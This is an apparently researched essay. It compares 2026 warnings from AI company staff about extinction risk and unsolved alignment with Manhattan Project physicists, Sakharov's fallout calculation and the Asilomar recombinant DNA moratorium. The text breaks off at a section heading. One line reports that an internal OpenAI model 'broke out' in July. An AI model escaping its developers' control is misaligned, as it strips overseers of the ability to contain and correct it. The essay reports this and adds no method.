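Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that Coxon was right. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. He called the risk from existing models low, GDN Online reports, but said he was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account.

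Later that month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his own figure of at least 10% in a video collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. The Jerusalem Post also quotes Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, who said the companies were racing "kind of blindfolded".

These were mostly safety staff making existing beliefs public. Hubinger and Nanda had both signed the July statement, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that prominent people in AI had quoted similar odds for years. This time, millions of people heard them. A project that asks worried employees to record videos can't show how many of their colleagues are worried.

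The figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's covers ten years, while Nanda's has no timeframe. In 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which might include disasters well short of extinction. Axios adds that people inside a company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although a passenger told that a plane had a 10% chance of crashing would refuse to board.

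### Company leaders call for restraint

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In August he had told reporters that Astra's cybersecurity abilities were a reason to expect new models to do unprecedented things in the real world. His comments suggest that test results had influenced him, but he did not say that he had been less worried before. On the day his essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

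The following weekend Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and "pace the frontier". Martin reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Amodei had already published an essay warning about the technology in January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought that essay's remedies were more valuable than its warnings. By September Amodei's recommendations had changed, and more of his rivals were willing to say the same thing in public.

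Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerated how much of the problem was coordination. A company that thinks its work is very dangerous can slow down by itself. The companies reply that a rival would then overtake them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries when he said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

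### How fast the systems are improving

Field's interviewees kept citing a benchmark from METR as a measure of how close automated research was. It rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete alone, measured by how long they would take a person. Field writes that this length has doubled about every six months since 2019, and that some analysts estimate about every four months since 2024. One company scientist told Field and colleagues in 2025 that reaching 40-hour tasks might take another five doublings. That would take until early 2028 at six months per doubling, or until spring 2027 at four.

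METR's results are public, so academics can follow the same trend as company staff, but staff also see its effects in their own work. According to Field, Anthropic says its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though this probably doesn't make them eight times as productive. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that a year earlier Claude had only offered suggestions and answers, but now it ran the experiments and Cloud wrote no code. This direct experience may matter more in future, because METR's trend is getting harder to measure. Test tasks that take people several days are difficult to build.

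By July 2026, some staff thought very little time was left. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote under the statement that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or four. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts thought an intelligence explosion was plausible within two years. Neither gave an earlier forecast for comparison, so their comments don't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

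A faster trend suggests that such systems will arrive sooner, but it is not evidence about whether people will control them. The 17 interviewees who feared that people would not adapt in time still have reason to think the danger is greater, because an earlier arrival leaves fewer years to prepare.

### Models kept inside the companies

Company staff also work with systems that outsiders never use. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on 8 September that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Both OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models that month, but The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI said on 28 September it had held back an even more powerful one. Field notes that the OpenAI model that broke out in July was also for internal use only.

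Staff may therefore have reasons for fear that nobody could find in the released models. But companies also hold models back for other reasons, so a decision to do so doesn't show that anyone's estimate of catastrophe has risen. In 12 of the 2025 interviews, people expected companies to withhold models to avoid helping competitors, and in 10 they pointed to the shortage of computing power. Some employees may also have less access than others to the newest systems. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the organisation was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024.

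In 2025, half of the interviewees with a clear view predicted that companies would keep more of their best models to themselves. If that happened, staff would be warning the public about systems that nobody outside the companies could examine.

### Publicity, regulation and pressure to sign

Critics suspected that the warnings were advertising. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A company that says its product might end humanity is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful, and the interviewees themselves had noted that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate to investors.

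That explanation fits company statements better than it fits Coxon. He gave up his Anthropic shares before he received them, and he still owns shares in OpenAI, which he accused of the same recklessness. Investors didn't act as if the warnings were good for business either. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone them down, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios, and Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the days after his September essay. These facts make it more likely that the warnings were sincere, but the warnings could still be wrong, because people who work and socialise together can share a mistake.

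The companies may also have wanted to influence regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company gives up little now by supporting tools that governments might use one day. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, said technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

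Bores's complaint is a good reason to discount the companies' endorsements, but a weaker reason to discount those of their employees, because the people who sign statements rarely direct the lobbying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had signed the statement, admitted to Axios in September that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. He called this "the big issue" and said OpenAI was not the only company with this problem.

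Staff might also have signed because their bosses had. The names at the top of the list included Amodei and three chief scientists, and the share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. Pressure could explain that pattern, but it could be explained equally well by Anthropic attracting people who were already worried. Two details count against strong pressure: about 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed on the first day, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories kept their names off the public list. Anonymity would be an odd choice for someone who wanted to please an employer that had endorsed the statement. It makes more sense for someone who agreed with the request but worried about what colleagues or a future employer would think.

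## Physicists who built nuclear weapons

Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, also kept quiet because they worried about future employers. Historians can now check those scientists' accounts against letters, dated reports and archives, and see whether their views lasted, which nobody can yet do for the staff of AI companies.

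### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

In early 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a young physicist in Warsaw, realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says he first rejected the idea, then spent months working out the justification that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who declined to advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Germany invaded Poland soon afterwards, and Rotblat, by then in Liverpool, proposed the research to James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory.

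Rotblat followed Chadwick to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr also warned him that a nuclear arms race between East and West might follow.

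Rotblat went on working. By his account, Chadwick told him in October of intelligence that Germany was not building a bomb. This removed his only reason for doing the work, and he decided to leave. According to his 2005 obituary in The New York Review of Books, he told its writer that Groves's remark had shocked him but that he left because of the news about Germany.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb. He thought most of those with doubts stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right, and they wanted to discuss the bomb's use only after the first test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared that saying so would harm their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority, and wrote that most scientists were content to let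 others decide how their work would be used.

These are one man's impressions of people who had made a different choice from his. Motivated reasoning may explain some of what he heard, but the argument about Japan had merit, because a shorter war would have been a real benefit whatever Germany was doing. Either way, because the scientists postponed the question, they had already built the bomb by the time they were ready to debate it.

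When Rotblat decided to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a dossier suggesting that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat used the dossier's own dates to refute it, but he had to promise not to tell colleagues why he was going. He told them he was concerned for his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the way to New York. The promise mattered more than the lost papers because it kept his colleagues from learning that someone had acted on doubts many of them shared.

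The story of Rotblat's departure has become simpler over the years. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Chadwick partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was worried that French scientists on the project would take its secrets home, and Chadwick could ease a diplomatic row by removing everyone who was not British, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. But the row began in December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave soon after October, the row could explain why Chadwick's side put up little resistance, though not why he asked.

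Rotblat gave the October date from memory 45 years later, and his interviewer questioned it because Allied investigators did not find their decisive evidence about Germany until the end of the year. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also identifies documents that contradict parts of his account.

Rotblat wrote in his essay that the bomb convinced him to move into medical research. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, dates that decision to the summer of 1945, after the bombing of Japan and the news that Rotblat's wife had not survived the war. He spent several more years rebuilding nuclear physics at Liverpool and did not take up his post at a London medical college until 1950. Chadwick warned him that the move would keep him out of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and it did until he was 86.

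Rotblat opposed nuclear weapons for the remaining 60 years of his life. He signed the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto against them and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences. But in 1985 he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

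### Chicago and Los Alamos in 1945

The Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory designed the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. By early 1945 the reactors were running in Washington State and most of the laboratory's work was over, while Los Alamos was hurrying towards the first test.

Leo Szilard, one of the Chicago scientists, had done as much as anyone to start the project. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he helped write the letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Szilard later said that once he stopped worrying about what Germany might do with a bomb, he began to worry about what the United States might do. His reason for changing course was much like Rotblat's, but he stayed on the project and tried to influence how the government used the bomb.

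Szilard sat on a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck, who had joined the project on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to senior officials. The Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945, based its case mainly on what would happen after the war. It argued that America could not keep the bomb to itself for long, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. No defence against the bomb was in sight, so safety would depend on an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. The committee recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

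A scientific panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied within days that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Szilard collected 70 signatures in Chicago for a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had first published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Groves held the petition back, and Truman did not see it before the bombing.

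Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, polled 150 of its scientists on 12 July. He asked them to choose one of five procedures:

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
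| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

In the poll, 83% of the scientists wanted some kind of demonstration, but 87% accepted full use of the bomb if Japan did not surrender. Only 13% wanted to keep it out of the war altogether. The most popular answer, "a military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous. It could mean an explosion over empty ground or an attack on a military base full of people. The poll shows that most of these scientists disagreed with the plan the government carried out, but not that they opposed using the weapon.

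Nobody took a similar poll at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller spoke to Oppenheimer about Szilard's petition and then declined to circulate it there. Rotblat recalled evenings when twenty or so people debated subjects such as the division of Germany but said little about the bomb's use. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, testified that he and his colleagues began thinking about the moral questions only around the time the bomb fell on Japan (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). But Robert Wilson, whose group Rotblat had worked in, remembered calling a meeting on the bomb's consequences, which ended with Oppenheimer persuading people to carry on.

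Spare time is a plausible explanation for the difference between Chicago and Los Alamos, since the two groups had joined for similar reasons and knew much the same physics. But Chicago also had Szilard and Franck, who would probably have organised people anywhere. Its scientists also had little left to build, so they could propose restraint without giving up a project of their own. The AI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were in the middle of a race, as the Los Alamos scientists had been, yet more than a thousand signed, so a heavy workload does not always keep people quiet.

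### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled that the first explosion had made the bomb's builders think it might mark the end of great wars. The Soviet test of 1949 made that harder to believe. Oppenheimer was then chair of the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei, and could be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

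In October 1949 the committee advised against developing the super bomb because the existing design looked unlikely to work and would use up materials needed for ordinary atomic bombs. Oppenheimer also signed an annex arguing on moral grounds that the United States could set an example and limit the "totality of war" by holding back. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the annex said a super bomb "should never be produced", and he later agreed under questioning that this meant opposing the whole programme, not just a rushed one.

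In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The old design called for igniting one end of a tube of liquid hydrogen so that the reaction would spread, but calculations showed that the reaction would lose heat too fast. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better method, in which radiation from an atomic bomb squeezes the hydrogen fuel before igniting it. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition.

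Oppenheimer explained why at a 1954 government hearing on his loyalty. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this had been true of the atomic bomb, and that he could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known what it learned by 1951.

This matches the curiosity Rotblat described at Los Alamos, but it fits poorly with the annex. Oppenheimer also testified that the committee had objected because its members disliked the weapon, not because it was impossible to make. A better design should not have answered that objection, since it made the weapon more likely to exist.

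Oppenheimer also gave a more defensible reason for the reversal, saying that his judgment had depended on what the enemy was likely to do. If a workable design exists, another country's physicists can find it too, so holding back achieves less. Soviet physicists did find it, and they tested a bomb of this type in November 1955. We can't tell from his testimony which reason mattered more in 1951, because in 1954 he was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, and he had a motive to say that new facts had made his old opposition outdated.

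Oppenheimer gave up his 1949 opposition to the hydrogen bomb in less than two years, but it later contributed to the loss of his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a hearing, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. The charges also covered his past links with communists. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

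### Andrei Sakharov and the 1955 test

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948. He wrote in a 1974 essay for The New York Review of Books that at the time he had had no doubt that a Soviet superweapon was vital for the balance of power. He was one of the main designers of the bomb tested in November 1955.

*Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) describes that test, drawing on Sakharov's memoirs. A layer of warm air above the cold ground bent the shock wave back towards the earth, which made it stronger than the physicists had predicted. A young soldier died when the wave collapsed a trench, and a two-year-old girl playing with blocks died when it collapsed a shelter. Sakharov did not hold himself personally responsible, but he "could not escape a feeling of complicity".

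At dinner that night, Sakharov proposed a toast, hoping that their bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. A senior officer answered with a lewd joke, meaning that scientists should make the weapon and leave its use to others. Sakharov wrote that he had already known this "in an abstract way" but now felt it with his whole being, and that it completely altered his thinking.

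This clearly shows the difference between describing a danger and experiencing it, but the account comes from memoirs written decades later. He also didn't learn from the deaths or the joke how much harm testing did. His 1958 paper is stronger evidence because he published it at the time and showed how he reached his conclusions.

### The calculation of 1958

In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, asked Sakharov to write against the "clean" bomb that American weapons scientists were promoting, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. A clean bomb would get nearly all its energy from fusion and so leave little of the usual fallout. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, thinks that an article by a colleague, O. I. Leipunskii, drew Sakharov's attention to another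 kind of contamination. Sakharov also credited Western campaigners such as the chemist Linus Pauling, but he did his own calculations.

Sakharov (1958) writes in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* that a one-megaton explosion, equal to a million tons of TNT, releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons. Nitrogen in the air absorbs them and turns into carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. A fusion bomb releases about as many neutrons per unit of energy as an ordinary atomic bomb, so a "clean" bomb produces about as much carbon-14 for the same energy.

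Plants and animals take in carbon-14 along with ordinary carbon. To find out how much radiation each extra atom would cause, Sakharov used the carbon-14 that already exists in nature. Cosmic rays create about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ atoms of it every second across the whole Earth, and a gram of carbon from living things undergoes 0.25 radioactive decays a second. Natural production and decay are in balance, so dividing one by the other gives the decays that a single new atom will eventually cause in each gram of carbon:

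0.25 / (1.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁰

One megaton therefore causes 2.25 × 10²⁶ × 2 × 10⁻²⁰ = 4.5 million decays per gram of carbon, spread over thousands of years. Carbon makes up about 18% of the body. Sakharov used this and the energy of each decay to calculate a total dose of 0.00075 roentgens, an old unit of radiation, though his rounded inputs give about 0.00065. Only someone who lived through the whole period would receive all of it.

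He then estimated the harm per roentgen. About 2% of births involved hereditary disease, and he took natural radiation to cause 5% of those cases at a dose of about 10 roentgens in a lifetime. That gives 0.02 × 0.05 / 10, or one case per 10,000 people per roentgen. He tripled this to allow for cancer, weakened immunity and early ageing. Finally he assumed a future population of 30 billion:

30 billion people × 0.00075 roentgens × 0.0003 cases per roentgen ≈ 6,700 victims per megaton

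Sakharov estimated that radioactive carbon from nuclear tests would harm 6,600 people per megaton. Radioactive strontium and caesium raised the total to about 10,000. He put all tests up to then at 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 people, and thought the true number might already be a million.

These victims would have been too few at any one time to notice. Von Hippel estimated that the carbon-14 from 50 megatons would at first harm about 40 people a year, or one in 750 million in a population of 30 billion. The total is large only because Sakharov assumed that even the smallest dose does proportional harm and added up the cases over about 8,000 years. If radiation were harmless below some threshold, the total would be close to zero.

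The estimate has held up, partly by luck. Von Hippel scaled Sakharov's carbon-14 figure up to the 440 megatons that all countries eventually exploded in the atmosphere and got about 3 million victims. Modern estimates of the dose and of cancer risk give 1.3 to 5.2 million. Sakharov assumed about three times as many future people as the UN's scientists do, but he underestimated the risk of cancer, so the errors roughly cancelled out. He was probably wrong about which illnesses matter most, because studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear hereditary damage.

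Sakharov also answered people who called the tests harmless because cosmic rays deliver a larger dose. He replied that two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's death rate, and that this did not make war normal. When others compared fallout with car accidents, he said that cars improve people's lives and that careless drivers are legally responsible. But nobody could ever prove which deaths a test had caused, he said, and the future victims could not defend themselves.

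### What Sakharov did with the number

Publishing the paper took little courage, because it appeared soon after the Soviet Union had announced a pause in testing and it embarrassed the Americans. Sakharov showed more conviction in July 1961, when he sent a note to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objecting to Khrushchev's decision to resume testing. Khrushchev told the assembled scientists that he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, according to the memoirs quoted in *Responsibility of the Scientist*.

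Sakharov then helped prepare the tests. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the 50-megaton Tsar Bomb, the most powerful weapon ever tested, which his team had developed. By his figure of 10,000 victims per megaton, it would harm about half a million people. The calculation had changed his beliefs and what he told those in power, but he had not yet stopped building bombs.

In September 1962 Sakharov spent weeks trying to prevent a test he considered technically useless because it nearly duplicated another. He threatened to resign and telephoned Khrushchev, but the ministry moved the explosion to an earlier hour. He wept at his desk and later wrote that he had learned "you cannot sit on two chairs at once".

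Sakharov had more success the next year. Negotiations on a test ban had stalled because nobody could reliably detect underground explosions, and he urged the government to accept a ban that excluded them. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed one in August 1963. In 1974 he said only that his suggestion might have helped.

Even then he stayed at the weapons laboratory, partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in a crisis. Bengio hears a similar argument from staff at AI companies. In 1968, after foreign newspapers published Sakharov's essay on peace and intellectual freedom, his bosses barred him from secret work, and he moved to a lower-paid research post. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 for his defence of human rights, and spent nearly seven years of the 1980s in internal exile.

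Sakharov opposed atmospheric testing for the rest of his life but never turned against his original reason for building the bomb. According to Fandom's *Andrei Sakharov*, he did not feel that he had "known sin", as Oppenheimer had said of physicists, and he thought American academics had treated Teller unfairly. He believed that if the United States had given up the hydrogen bomb, Soviet leaders would have seen either a trick or a stupid mistake to exploit, and would have built their own anyway. If he was right, the example of restraint that Oppenheimer's committee proposed in 1949 would not have persuaded Soviet leaders to hold back.

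## Biologists and recombinant DNA from 1971 to the 1980s

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments. No accident had happened and no result had shown that the work was dangerous, but everyone complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). By contrast, the US government had gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb after Oppenheimer's committee advised against it in 1949. Within four years of the biologists' request, several of the eleven had concluded that they had overestimated the risk.

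Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Many bacteria carry a few extra genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside the cell. A biologist can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, put the plasmid into a bacterium, and grow billions of copies of the gene overnight. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a Stanford Hospital patient in the 1920s.

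### Pollack's telephone call

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry genes into mammalian cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. His group also planned to put DNA containing the virus's genes into *E. coli*. According to the Science History Institute's magazine, Distillations, his student Janet Mertz described the plan in the summer of 1971 at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher there, telephoned Berg.

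Pollack objected to putting tumour genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". He later compared the situation to the time before Hiroshima. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that Berg saw no reason for alarm. Many laboratory workers had handled SV40, and early batches of polio vaccine had contained it, without apparent harm.

Berg then asked other people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how about 80 people at a summer school in Sicily argued over the plan until midnight. That autumn Berg told his co-workers to postpone the *E. coli* step. In a 1997 oral history, he said he could not rule out that the bacteria would escape and fill people's intestines with cancer genes.

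Nobody had learned anything new about SV40 between the call and the decision. Pollack had pointed out a risk that Berg's reassuring facts did not cover. People who swallowed contaminated vaccine had been exposed to the virus, but not to a living bacterium that might multiply inside them and carry the virus's genes. Berg could also postpone this step without giving up much. His team went on joining SV40 to other DNA in the test tube and published the method in 1972.

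### From one experiment to a moratorium

Berg's method was difficult, so few laboratories could have copied it. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme called EcoRI, which cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Each cut leaves short single strands that stick to any other end EcoRI has cut. Berg recalled that "now anybody could do it," because a researcher could cut two kinds of DNA with EcoRI, mix them and seal the joins.

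Many of the newcomers were biochemists who had never learned to handle germs. They used their mouths to suck liquids containing viruses into glass tubes. When Berg's own staff had blood tests, almost all had antibodies to SV40.

In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small scientific meeting, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, describes what followed in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers from Cambridge asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning, after about half an hour, those still at the meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The chairs, Maxine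 Singer and Dieter Söll, published their letter in *Science*.

The Academy asked Berg for help. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up, and he told Time he was "really shocked". He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

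In July the group asked scientists to defer two kinds of work. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. It asked only for caution in work that put other animal DNA into bacteria. Berg later told Discover that moving *E. coli* genes into *E. coli* was something "you can do in your kitchen sink".

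Eleven people signed the letter, though not all for the same reason. Cohen had asked to join Berg's group, and Berg had turned him down. According to an account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen feared that the group would restrict his field but not its own, and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg then invited him to sign. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

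### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

On the second day a working group proposed detailed rules for experiments with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of its members had handled bacteria that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure and one of the eleven signatories, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

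The British biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard. He then promoted what he called biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This helped cautious and impatient scientists agree, because they did not have to settle how dangerous a gene was if whatever carried it would die after escaping.

On the third evening, lawyers addressed the meeting. One of them recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they had come to explain how severely society would punish the escape of a dangerous organism. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described negligence, strict liability (responsibility for harm even without fault) and workers' compensation. He suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over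 the rules.

Fredrickson thinks this talk made the scientists determined to finish the job themselves, and the organisers worked through the night on a statement. He did not attend, but he used the tape recordings and interviewed participants. The lawyers had made disagreement look expensive, which gave the scientists a reason to accept rules, but they had said nothing about bacteria that would make the danger seem greater.

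The next morning an overwhelming majority backed Brenner's sentence, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Just before lunch, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson, who later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad", voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The vote therefore overstates how much people agreed about the danger.

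NIH's advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines that banned some experiments and ranked the others by supposed hazard. Riskier work needed a more secure laboratory, a weaker bacterium or both.

### The evidence that lowered concern

Curtiss's laboratory produced the best-known weakened strain, χ1776. The strain could not build its cell wall without a chemical supplied by the laboratory, and bile in the gut killed it.

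Ordinary K-12 also turned out to be unlikely to cause an epidemic. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had studied what happened when people swallowed it, and told the Asilomar meeting that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the fear that foreign DNA would turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Fredrickson writes that the working group at Asilomar had made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Some of the later reassurance therefore came from evidence biologists already had in 1975.

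Other evidence came from the research itself. Using the new methods, biologists discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions, which the cell has to edit out before it can use the gene's instructions. Bacteria can't do this editing, so a bacterium that picks up a random piece of human DNA will rarely make the human protein. Some of the experiments that people feared could also show whether the fear was justified, so the moratorium delayed some of this evidence.

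Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH made the most direct test, using polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. It infects mice very easily and leaves antibodies in their blood, so mice are sensitive detectors of it. The team spliced the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened K-12, and gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. Mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected.

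For comparison, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) gave animals the viral DNA without bacteria in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected into mice, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the whole virus, but an average dose of a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect them. Animals that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, were not infected.

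The bacteria probably did even less than bare DNA because researchers have to cut open polyoma's ring of DNA to insert it in a plasmid. To make a working virus, a mouse cell would have to remove the viral DNA exactly and close the ring again. If the plasmid holds two copies end to end, a complete set of genes runs across the join, and a cell can release it more easily. Some mice became infected when researchers injected them with material containing double copies.

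Suppose a biologist had put the chance that K-12 in the gut could pass a tumour virus to an animal at 10%, and thought that the mouse experiment would reveal this four times out of five if it were true. The clean feeding result should have lowered the estimate to about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

That is a large reduction, but it applies only to K-12 and similar viruses. It has little bearing on the risk of adding a toxin gene to a bacterium that already causes disease.

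The historian Susan Wright has accused the planners of designing these tests to reassure the public. According to Grist, the transcript of a planning meeting records one person saying that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but went "politically in the wrong direction". Others wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". Grist also reports that some animals developed tumours, and that NIH still told reporters in 1979 that the research was "perfectly safe".

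The transcript is a good reason to distrust the press conference, but a weaker reason to reject the experiment. Polyoma was a demanding test because mice catch it so readily, and feeding mattered more than injection because the worry in 1971 had been about bacteria in the gut. But the planners left out known pathogens, so they did not test the more dangerous cases.

NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages. It made its first major revision in December 1978, three months before the comparison with bare DNA appeared in a journal, but it probably knew the results already because its own scientists had done the work. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt most experiments with E. coli K-12, and further revisions followed in the 1980s. By 1995, Berg and Singer write, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

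### Watson's reversal and Berg's

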